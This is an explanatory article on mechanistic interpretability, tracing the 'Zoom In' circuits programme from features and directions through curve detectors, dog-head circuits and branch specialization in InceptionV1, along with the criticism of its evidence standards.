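# Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders: from "Zoom In" to the interpretation of language models

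## What is inside a neural network that could be read?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine the quantities that a network calculates between input and answer, and try to establish what those quantities stand for and how they combine. People design the procedure by which a network learns, but they do not specify what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field.

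An influential research programme in the field began in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI. The paper proposed that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The evidence came from an image classifier. Researchers later applied the approach to language models, where it came to depend on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's internal state into many simpler pieces. Researchers still disagree about whether the model itself computes with those pieces.

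A neural network has two kinds of numbers that someone might try to read. Weights are learned during training and then stay fixed. Activations are the intermediate results that the network computes afresh for each input. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out all of these numbers, but they come without labels.

### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron in an artificial network performs a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. In the image networks that Olah and colleagues studied, that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

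Suppose a neuron has three inputs, which measure how strongly wheels, windows and fur appear in part of a photograph. Its weights are 1, 0.5 and −2, and its bias is −0.5. A photograph of a car gives inputs of 3, 2 and 0, so the total is 3 + 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 3.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. A photograph of a dog leaning out of a car gives inputs of 1, 2 and 3, so the total is 1 + 1 − 6 − 0.5 = −4.5, which ReLU turns into 0. These outputs, 3.5 and 0, are the neuron's activations on the two photographs. Positive weights excite the neuron and negative weights inhibit it, so someone who knew what the three inputs meant could look at the weights and guess that this is a crude car detector. In a real network the inputs aren't labelled "wheels", "windows" and "fur", and most of the work of interpreting the network is finding out what they measure.

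Neurons are arranged in layers. In the simplest arrangement, all the neurons in a layer take the same inputs, and their outputs are the inputs to the next layer. Without ReLU or a similar function, stacked layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations, and the ordered list of these is the layer's activation vector. This vector is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, one for each neuron.

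The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The network processes some examples, and a formula called the loss turns its mistakes into a single number, which is higher when the answers are worse. Calculus then shows how much a slight change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the whole process many times. This procedure is called gradient descent. Nobody decides what a particular neuron should respond to. The image classifier behind *Zoom In* was trained only to sort photographs into categories, yet it developed neurons that respond to curves. *Curve detectors* says that these neurons "fell out of gradient descent".

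### Directions

Reading one neuron at a time is only one way to read a layer. In a layer with two neurons, one input might produce outputs of 5 and 0, which make the activation vector (5, 0), while another input produces 5 and 5. Someone who watches only the first neuron sees 5 both times and cannot tell the inputs apart.

Combining the neurons with weights of 0.8 and −0.6 gives 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 0 = 4 for the first input and 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 for the second. The pair (0.8, −0.6) is a direction in the layer's activation space. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives the dot product, which measures how far the activation vector extends along that direction. This direction picks out cases where the first neuron is active without the second, which neither neuron indicates by itself.

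A single neuron is also a direction. In the example, the first neuron is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1). A layer has only as many of these directions as it has neurons, but it has infinitely many others, which combine several neurons. The weighted sum inside a neuron of the next layer is a dot product between that neuron's weights and the activation vector, so later layers routinely respond to these combinations.

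Single neurons are still a reasonable place to start because ReLU acts on each one separately, which sets the neuron axes apart from every other direction in the space. Barez and colleagues call this a privileged basis, which is the standard term. A privileged basis makes it more plausible that individual neurons mean something, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Convolution and InceptionV1

A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights at every place in an image, so it needs fewer weights. This works because whatever helps to detect an edge in the top left corner will help in the bottom right too.

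Suppose a three-by-three grid has −1 in each cell of the left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right column. When it lies over a patch of nine pixels that is dark on the left (brightness 0) and light on the right (brightness 1), the three pixels in the right column contribute 1 each and the total is 3. On an evenly lit patch, the left and right columns cancel and the total is 0. On a patch that is light on the left and dark on the right, the total is −3, which ReLU turns into 0. When the grid slides across a photograph, it marks the places where dark changes to light from left to right. In deeper layers, the inputs are the activations of earlier neurons instead of pixels, and the connection between two neurons is a grid of weights, one for each relative position.

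The programme began with a convolutional network called InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, trained it on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, each in one of 1,000 categories. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights. Most of these layers are in nine modules, numbered from 3a to 5b, which apply filters of different sizes in parallel. It won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet competition. The winning entry averaged the outputs of seven versions of the network over 144 crops of each photograph, and the correct category was missing from its top five predictions 6.67% of the time. A single network given one crop of each photograph had an error rate of 10.07% on the same measure.

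"Neuron" has a slightly unusual sense in such a network, because each neuron runs at many positions in the image. Module 4c has 512 neurons and a 14 by 14 grid of positions, so a single photograph yields 196 activation vectors with 512 entries each. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), an earlier study of the same network, treats each vector as a record of one patch of the image. InceptionV1 is long out of date as a classifier, but it suited interpretability research because it did a hard task with only around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to examine one by one.

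### Transformers

Language models have a different design, the transformer. It takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by looking up a vector for each. Every layer then adds its output to the vector at each token's position, so at any depth that vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

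Each layer of a standard transformer adds to the stream in two steps. First, attention heads move information between positions. A head working at the last word of "the capital of France is" scores the preceding tokens for relevance and may copy information from the position of "France". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer then works on each position separately. It contains neurons of the kind described above, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and adds a weighted combination of their outputs back to the stream. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 such layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to give a high probability to the token that came next in the original text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 if the model gave the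 right token a probability of one half and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred.

Newer models vary these parts. Barez and colleagues mention Meta's Llama 3, which uses gated functions in place of ReLU, and DeepSeek-V3, whose MLP layers consist of many separate "experts". All of these models have a residual stream, and no ReLU acts on its individual entries. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. There is therefore no particular reason to expect individual entries to have a meaning, so anyone who wants to read the stream has to look for directions in it.

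### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers in this programme think the network usually represents it as a direction. A circuit is a part of the network made of features and the weighted connections between them. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to a single thing and polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. For example, one neuron in module 4e of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The programme's main explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons.

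"Feature" is the least settled of these words. Olah and colleagues called any number that depends on the input a feature, and claimed separately that the features in real networks are meaningful. Under Barez and colleagues' stricter definition, a feature must both predict the presence of a concept and have a causal effect on behaviour that involves it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Batson and colleagues count the lack of a satisfactory formal definition among the field's most significant open questions.

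### Correlation and intervention

Suppose the photographs that most activate a neuron all show beds. This correlation between the neuron and beds is weaker evidence than it looks. Sharkey and colleagues note that people can often find a plausible theme in the top examples for an arbitrarily chosen direction, and that annotators have interpreted the same direction very differently depending on which dataset the examples came from. Even if the neuron does track beds, the rest of the network might not use its output.

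Researchers can test what a component does by ablating it, which means removing it or setting its output to zero, and seeing what changes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ablated a bed neuron in AlexNet, an older image network that they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. They set the neuron's weights and bias to zero, so that it contributed nothing on any image. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on bedrooms fell by 15 percentage points and on youth hostels by 23.

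Both numbers are needed because an ablation can only reveal effects on the behaviour that someone measures. Earlier in 2018, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* had reported that removing neurons with a strong preference for one category did no more damage than removing neurons without one, and had concluded that such a preference is a poor guide to a neuron's importance. Zhou and colleagues reproduced the finding for overall accuracy, but that measure averages over 365 categories, so a heavy loss on two or three of them barely changes it.

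Researchers can also ablate most of a layer at once and test what the network can still do. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes an experiment that removed all but 20 of the 512 neurons in one layer of a scene classifier, keeping those that mattered most for "ski resort". The network still recognised 77.7% of ski resorts, a loss of 3.7 points, while its accuracy over all categories fell to 2.1%. The four most important neurons responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

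Activation patching is a gentler intervention than deletion. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies some activations from one run into the other. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the prompts are "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying one component's activations from the Italian run into the French run moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information that the difference between the answers depends on. The test can't show which components carry information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

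Correlation and intervention can give conflicting results. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, whose tokens are patches of an image, to count black shapes. They measured correlation with probes, simple classifiers that learn to predict a property (here the count) from a network's activations. In the final layers, probes on the patches that held shapes recovered the count more than 90% of the time, yet patching those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers the probes did poorly, but patching one shape's activations from an image with two shapes into an image with one could change the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the final answer comes from a separate summary token, which has already collected the necessary information by the last layers. The experiment covers one small network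 and artificial images, but there is a similar mismatch between decoding and behaviour in the brain. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people will categorise it.

Interventions also have limits. Zeroing a component can push a network into a state it never reaches in ordinary use, and its behaviour there may not show how it normally works. Ablation after training also cannot establish that the network had to learn such a component. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes this point about single neurons. Finally, a successful intervention does not rule out other mechanisms that could produce the same result. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends treating a circuit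 found this way as a way to influence the behaviour, and calling it the mechanism only after excluding the alternatives.

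## What did the 2020 essay "Zoom In" claim?

*Zoom In* appeared in Distill, an online machine learning journal. Olah and colleagues proposed to start with individual neurons, and even individual weights, and to spend thousands of hours on them if necessary, while most interpretability researchers at the time wanted a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. The title refers to moments in the history of science when a new instrument gave researchers new things to study. For example, microscopes revealed cells, and biologists could then ask questions that more careful zoology would never have raised.

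### The three claims

The first claim is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. Most of the essay's examples are single neurons, but the definition also allows combinations of neurons, because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues believed that a typical neuron is understandable, but did not claim that every neuron is. Their examples included neurons that detect curves, dog heads, and boundaries between coarse and fine patterns.

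The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand. Many of the circuits that Olah and colleagues studied had fewer than a dozen features. The network already contains the weight between any two connected neurons, but researchers have to calculate the weight if one end of the connection is a direction. For example, if a neuron has weights of 2 and 1 on two neurons in the previous layer, its weight on the direction (0.8, −0.6) in that layer is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. Olah and colleagues had expected a mess, but reported that they could read algorithms off the weights once they knew what the features were.

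The third claim, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. "Zoom In" described its evidence for this as only anecdotal. Olah and colleagues had seen a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in several image networks with different designs. Earlier researchers had found neurons in different networks whose activations were highly correlated, but Olah and colleagues did not consider this conclusive, since detectors for different features, such as fur and dogs' bodies, would also be highly correlated. A proper test would require finding the same features in many networks and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. If the claim were false, circuits research could continue, but its results would not carry over between networks, so researchers would have to concentrate on a few especially important models.

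Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative. They meant them both as statements about what networks are like and as advice on how to study them. If some of what a network represents does not correspond to directions, the first claim is false as a general statement, but looking for directions might still be the most productive way to work. There are also other ways to study networks. Barez and colleagues mention researchers in the 1990s who sorted the internal states of a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, into a small number of types. They then described the network as a machine that moves between those types.

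Olah and colleagues cited Theodor Schwann, a founder of cell theory, to explain why they made such strong claims on limited evidence. In 1839 Schwann claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms, and that cells form much as crystals do. Modern biology still accepts the first two claims, but the third was badly wrong, since new cells come from the division of existing ones. Olah and colleagues thought a bold claim was worth stating clearly even if it might turn out to be as wrong as Schwann's third.

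### Earlier work on single neurons

The idea that neurons in image networks mean something was already familiar in 2020. Feature visualisation, which Olah had helped to develop, provided some of the support for it. In this technique, a program starts with a meaningless image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise one neuron's activation, until the image shows something the neuron responds to strongly.

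In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a measurement instead of a researcher's judgement to identify what a neuron detects. They collected photographs in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to each of more than a thousand concepts, such as "lamp" or "leg". For each neuron, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared these with the labels. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area covered by either. For example, if 100 pixels are marked, 80 are labelled and 60 are both, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if its score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, but they report that comparisons between networks came out much the same at other thresholds.

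Bau and colleagues used this score to test an earlier finding that random combinations of neurons looked just as meaningful as the neurons themselves. They randomly rotated the activation space of a 256-neuron layer in AlexNet, which replaced each neuron with a mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer could undo it, yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This is good evidence that training had aligned many concepts with individual neurons, at least in that layer. However, the method can only find concepts that someone has labelled. The labels covered objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, but not boundaries between coarse and fine patterns.

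Neither of these studies explained how a network computes its features from earlier ones. Olah had begun looking for explanations in the weights in 2018. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (*Mechanistic?*, 2024), he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency methods. Those methods highlight the pixels that mattered most to an answer, and they dominated interpretability research on images at the time.

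### Texture and selectivity

*Zoom In* also replied to sceptics who thought that image networks mostly detect textures, so that an apparent dog detector might really be a fur detector. The best-known evidence for this view came from Geirhos and colleagues (2018), who made hybrid images, such as one with the shape of a boat and the texture of a chair. Networks tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape.

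Later work has weakened this result. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed texture also filled the background, so it covered more of the image than the shape did. The people in the experiment answered by choosing from buttons showing outlines of objects, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture. When they cut each photograph into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%.

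So the network depended heavily on shape, but mainly on the shape of small parts. It still kept 83% when Burgert and colleagues shuffled a three-by-three grid, which leaves more of the parts whole but scrambles their arrangement. The experiment counts against the view that networks use only texture, but it doesn't show how much they rely on the arrangement of parts, which many of the circuits in *Zoom In* are supposed to detect.

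A second challenge was the finding, described earlier, that a neuron's preference for one category is a poor guide to its importance. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind measured this preference with an index:

selectivity = (highest category average − average over the other categories) / (sum of the two)

A neuron with an average activation of 3 on the category that activates it most and 1 on the others has a selectivity score of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. In convolutional networks trained on small photographs in ten categories, the rank correlation between a neuron's score and the damage from removing it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage.

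This result is compatible with *Zoom In*, because a preference for a category is different from a preference for a feature. A neuron that responds to curves in wheels, cups and snail shells would score low on category preference, even though it detects one specific feature. Morcos and colleagues suggested that their findings might extend to features, which they said they had not examined.

### Interpretability as a natural science

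Olah and colleagues thought such disagreements were hard to settle because the field had no shared standard of evidence. They drew on Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In what Kuhn called normal science, researchers share a paradigm, a common view of what to study and how to judge results. Without one, they struggle to make progress. Interpretability seemed to lack a paradigm, since researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate a finding.

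Some interpretability researchers wanted benchmarks to score their methods, like those used for classifiers. Others wanted user studies to test whether explanations help people. Both measure how useful a method is. Olah and colleagues wanted to know whether its results are true, and proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making claims that an experiment could refute. Their main example was that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change.

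The crude car detector described earlier had an activation of 0 on the photograph of a dog leaning out of a car. If the fur input is what keeps the activation at 0, setting that input's weight to zero should leave only the wheels, the windows and the bias, giving an activation of 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. The change should have no effect on photographs without fur. If the edited neuron also became more active on pictures of carpets, for example, the label "fur" would be wrong.

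"Zoom In" acknowledged a drawback of this precision, which is that a claim about one circuit covers very little of what a network does. It expressed the hope that claims about the behaviour of whole models could eventually be broken down into claims about circuits, but gave no example. It also left a weight-editing test of its most elaborate circuit, the one for dog heads, to a later article.

### Early objections

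In October 2020 Morcos returned to the subject with a colleague at Facebook AI Research. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition. They listed *Zoom In* among the works that based claims on visualisations or other qualitative properties of neurons. A striking picture can make people feel they understand a neuron, whether or not the picture is accurate. For example, if a neuron responds to random static, a program that searches for its ideal input may produce a plain grey square instead of static.

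They illustrated the kind of hypothesis they wanted by improving a deliberately weak one, that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" is undefined. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable, but finding them would not show that they matter. A better prediction is that removing them will reduce accuracy. In the strongest version, removing neurons selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, with a larger reduction for more selective neurons. A rival hypothesis is that the network relies on combinations of neurons. If so, removing a curve-selective combination should do more damage than removing single neurons.

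The criticism applies to the first claim of *Zoom In*, since "fundamental unit" is no easier to test than "foundation". It applies less well to the work on particular features. Olah and colleagues listed seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors, including their responses to artificial curves at controlled angles and how later neurons use their output. *Curve Circuits* (2021) then described artificial curve detectors that the researchers had built by hand from their understanding of the originals. These responded to curves of various sizes and orientations much as the originals did. The reconstruction would probably have failed if the researchers had misunderstood the algorithm. But it does not completely answer Leavitt and Morcos, because it doesn't show how much the network's accuracy depends on detecting curves.

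The wider dispute about standards has continued. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that mechanistic research comes closer than other interpretability work to what Leavitt and Morcos asked for, but that many of its hypotheses are still only weakly or moderately falsifiable.

Leavitt and Morcos also warned about hand-picked examples. *Zoom In* discusses a handful of features from a network with about 10,000 neurons, and its statement about the typical neuron rests on the authors' experience, not on a count. *Curve detectors* explains the choice of curves. They are easy to draw artificially, and the neurons that detect them are close enough to the input for researchers to trace every connection back to it. This makes curves a good test of the method, but also an unusually easy one. A follow-up article covered every neuron in the first five layers, which answers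 the charge of selection better, but it left out the deeper layers, where features are harder to identify.

Another early objection concerned residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to a residual stream, as in a transformer. These networks can be very deep, and a long series of small adjustments seems more like gradually reshaping the data than assembling a car from wheels and windows. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in one residual network, which is some evidence that recognisable features can form in networks of this design.

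Voss and colleagues (2021) gave a fuller reply in *Branch Specialization*. Because the blocks' outputs are added together, a later block need not build on the one just before it, and the two can to some extent work in parallel on different things. They reported that blocks in very deep residual networks typically specialise. They also expected the residual stream to be unusually polysemantic, and advised researchers to look at the neurons inside the blocks instead. This supports the search for features in residual networks, though the residual stream may be hard to interpret.

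Other readers were enthusiastic, including Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter. The thoroughness of the evidence impressed him. He thought the hand-built curve circuit, with around 50,000 parameters, validated the method, but noted that large language models had billions. He considered universality the most speculative of the three claims.

### The Circuits thread and the end of Distill

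*Zoom In* opened a series of short articles in Distill called the Circuits thread. The thread was an open collaboration that anyone could join through a public chat channel, and invited experts in neighbouring fields published comments alongside the articles. One article, by Voss and colleagues, reported that all 30 curve-related neurons in one layer of InceptionV1 had formed in a single branch, which held only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes commented that many of their colleagues would expect such specialisation in the brain to require developmental mechanisms specific to each area, whereas in these networks it emerged without any special rules.

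The thread's last articles appeared in April 2021. That July the journal's volunteer editors announced a one-year hiatus, which they said might become indefinite. In *Distill Hiatus* (2021), which Olah and Cammarata helped draft, they described burnout after spending more than 50 hours improving some of the early articles. They had also come to doubt that a journal was the right format, partly because critics objected to how many articles Distill's own editors had written. They now expected most such work to be self-published. Several Circuits researchers had meanwhile moved to the AI company Anthropic, where they turned from images to language and started a successor series, the Transformer Circuits thread.

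## What did researchers find inside a vision network?

The most detailed study in the Circuits thread covered ten neurons. They are in module 3b of InceptionV1, and each responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels at a particular orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. In *Curve detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues developed the four that rely on images, mostly using neuron 379. They had expected to understand the curve neurons in a week, but spent months on them.

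### Evidence from images

One of the arguments comes from feature visualisation, the technique of adjusting an image to raise a neuron's activation. The edge detector described earlier, for example, has weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right, so brightening a pixel under the right column raises its total and brightening one under the left column lowers it. A program that starts from random noise will therefore lighten the right side and darken the left a little at each step, until the patch shows a sharp edge. In deeper layers the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the program has to recalculate the effects before every step.

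For the ten curve neurons, the program always produces a curve, even when Cammarata and colleagues set it to favor varied images. That variety should have revealed any other pattern that activates the neurons about as strongly. Olah and colleagues see the result as evidence that curves cause the neurons to activate, because the program changes the noise only in ways that raise the activation.

A neuron's ideal image may not show how it responds to photographs, so the researchers also examined images from ImageNet. Neuron 379 is active in only 11% of cases. Its strongest activations come from clear curves in its preferred orientation, and its weaker ones from curves that are too flat or slightly tilted. Curves more than 45 degrees from that orientation produce the most negative totals, which ReLU turns into zero.

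Cammarata sorted more than 800 of these images by hand, without seeing the activations. The neuron was highly selective for curves when it was strongly active, but most activations are weak. The researchers therefore weighted each image by the size of its activation. For example, if a neuron outputs 10 on nine images and 100 on a tenth, the tenth image supplies 100 of the total of 190, or 53%. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of neuron 379's output.

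The other 45% came from images that Cammarata had labelled as having no curve, or a curve in a very different orientation. He and his colleagues attributed these to labelling errors and noisy images. To support this, they multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight, which gives its contribution to neuron 379, and visualised the neurons that contributed most. Many of the resulting pictures showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This is weaker evidence than the labels, because the pictures are feature visualisations and the previous layer's main contributors are line and curve detectors, which would tend to produce curved pictures anyway.

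Artificial images give a cleaner test, because the researcher controls everything in them. Simple drawings of curves raised neuron 379's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. Colour made little difference, and the neuron responded to curves with a wide range of radii. It responded partially to straight edges, but only in a narrow band of orientations, and its response to a sharp angle grew as the researchers rounded the corner. The neuron is a fragile detector, though, because barely perceptible changes in a curve could move its activation by several standard deviations.

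The last argument from images is about how the ten neurons respond as a group. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron's activation gradually fell and the activation of the neuron with the next orientation rose. Together the ten respond to curves in most orientations, with two large gaps. Other neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, help fill these gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports more curve detectors there, found with sparse autoencoders.

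### Reading the circuit from the weights

The three remaining arguments concern the connections between neurons. Module 3a, one step earlier, has simpler curve detectors. The connection from one of these to a detector in 3b is a five-by-five grid of weights. When the two neurons have similar orientations, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later neuron becomes active when the earlier one detects pieces of curve all along a larger curve, each tangent to it. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the same path are negative.

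Suppose a later neuron has a weight of 1 on an early arch detector at three positions along an arch, and a weight of −1 on the early detector for upside-down arches at the same positions. If the arch detector has activations of 2, 3 and 2 at those positions, the total is 7. A stray fragment that activates it at only one position gives 2 or 3. If the upside-down detector has the three activations instead, the total is −7, which ReLU turns into 0. This inhibition may explain why the early detectors respond weakly to curves 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, while the later ones don't respond to them.

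These grids simplify the network slightly. In this part of InceptionV1, the signal first passes through a small set of intermediate neurons. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together to get a direct connection, which ignores the ReLU in between. They also acknowledged that many smaller weights had no known role.

Neurons in the next module combine the outputs of the curve detectors into detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, which is also consistent with the label. At that depth the label becomes harder to apply. One neuron in module 4a looks like another curve detector, but it mostly responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues therefore preferred to call it a tilted circle detector, though they admitted that this was a judgement call.

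The final argument is the hand-built circuit in *Curve Circuits*, which responded to drawn curves much as the original did. Olah said in a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that it contained hundreds of neurons in five layers and that a small Python program filled in all the weights. The program followed the researchers' account of the learned circuit, in which edge detectors combine into lines and small curves, and then into larger curves. Changes in colour and texture disrupted the artificial neurons more than the learned ones, so the researchers had captured how the network detects the shape of a curve, but not everything that lets it do so in photographs.

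### High-low frequency detectors

Anyone might expect to find curve detectors in an image network, which raises the worry that researchers can only recognise features they already had in mind. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less obvious case, a family of fifteen neurons in module 3a. Each responds to an image patch with a rapidly varying pattern (high frequency) on one side and a smooth or slowly varying one (low frequency) on the other. A typical example is a hummingbird's feathered head in front of a blurred background.

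The weights show how these neurons work. Most of the input to the whole family comes from two groups of neurons in the previous layer. One group responds to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones. In a detector for fine texture on the left, the first group has positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right, while the second group has the reverse. The other detectors use the same two groups, with the arrangement of weights rotated. The researchers checked this interpretation with artificial patterns and found that each group's response depended on frequency and hardly at all on orientation.

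The high-low frequency detectors seem to help the network find boundaries. Of the 20 neurons in the next module with the strongest connections to this family, eight help detect boundaries. Many of these respond the same way whichever side has the fine pattern, which makes sense, since either side of a boundary might be in focus. The high-low frequency detectors also respond to changes of texture within a single object, so they are not boundary detectors themselves.

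### The dog-head circuit

*Zoom In* describes a four-layer circuit in InceptionV1 that recognises dogs' heads. The ImageNet categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so the network has many neurons that respond to parts of dogs. Over three layers, one set of neurons detects heads facing left and a mirror-image set detects heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other, which sharpens the distinction. In the fourth layer, neurons with positive weights on both sets respond to a dog's head facing either way.

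Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced separate pathways for heads facing left and right, because a neuron that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would also recognise both. The weights show that the position of the parts matters. For example, neurons that detect a head joined to a neck have positive weights for the head only on the correct side. The later neurons that respond to heads facing either way have weights in different positions for each direction, so that the snout ends up in the same place.

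In his talk, Olah reported that disabling the neuron for right-facing heads with necks made the network misclassify animals facing right, as expected from the account of the circuit. This is good evidence that the pathway affects the network's answers. It does not show how much dog recognition depends on the pathway as a whole, because eyes, snouts and fur also influence the later head detectors through more direct connections. The shuffling experiments by Burgert and colleagues, described earlier, also suggest caution, because ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when large parts of a photograph were in the wrong places.

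### Motifs

Systems biologists use the word "motif" for a pattern of connections that recurs in many biological networks. Olah and colleagues borrowed the word because they kept finding the same arrangements in different circuits, and they thought motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits. The dog-head circuit is an example of a motif they called "unioning over cases", in which the network detects several versions of something separately and then combines them. The motif also occurs much earlier in the network. Some neurons in the first layer respond to an edge with the dark side on the left, and others to an edge with the dark side on the right. Neurons in the second layer combine the two and respond to both.

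Another motif is equivariance, which means that a change to the input produces a matching rearrangement of the activations. This can be written as f(g·x) = g·f(x), where x is the image, f computes the activations, and g is the change on the left side and the matching rearrangement on the right. For example, four curve detectors at 90-degree intervals might have activations of 9, 2, 0 and 2 on an image. Turning the image by 90 degrees shifts each activation to the next detector, giving 2, 9, 2 and 0.

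Convolution guarantees equivariance to changes of position, because the same weights apply everywhere in the image. InceptionV1 has no such guarantee for rotation, but rotated copies of features are common in its early layers. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) also describes families of neurons that differ in size or colour, and mirror-image pairs in the middle layers. Equivariance makes interpretation much easier, because explaining one member of a family largely explains the others.

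They tested the idea by training a new network in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. In the layer corresponding to module 3b, this network developed counterparts of many of InceptionV1's rotated families, including curve, boundary and fur detectors. It classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, but the result still supports the idea, since the families would have had little reason to reappear if they had existed only in the researchers' descriptions.

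### Families and branches

Detailed studies of a few neurons reveal little about the network's other ten thousand. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families. Most neurons in the first layer detect either edges or contrasts between colours. In the third layer, about a quarter detect lines, and a few detect tiny curves and corners. Detectors for triangles, small circles and the absence of colour appear in the fourth layer (module 3a), and detectors for object boundaries, spirals, parted fur and crude heads appear in the fifth (3b).

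The overview also shows why examining each neuron carefully can be worthwhile. Network Dissection, the automatic labelling method of Bau and colleagues, matched one neuron in 3b most closely with cats, but the neuron seems to detect whiskers pointing left. However, the overview's own labels vary in quality. Olah and colleagues spent only a few minutes on some neurons, and they regarded many of the families as convenient groupings that might not reflect anything in the network.

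Olah estimated in his talk that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including around 80% of those in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, that 80% is about 850 neurons, so the team would have understood about 2,150 of the remaining 9,000, or roughly a quarter.

Each of InceptionV1's modules consists of parallel branches, and neurons with related functions tend to form in the same branch. The 30 curve-related neurons mentioned earlier are one example. *Branch Specialization* also reports that all nine neurons in 3a that distinguish colour from black and white are in a branch with only 32 of the module's 256 neurons. If neurons fell into branches at random, the probability of this would be about (32/256)⁹, or less than one in a hundred million.

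Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the branch also uses larger filters than its neighbours, which might suit certain features. Voss and colleagues noted that the corresponding branch in 3b has filters of the same size but specialises in curves instead. They suggested that specialisation reinforces itself during training, as the first part of a branch learns features useful to the second part, and the second part comes to rely on them. They lacked a full classification of the later layers, but Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, has since found examples of specialisation in modules 4a to 4e.

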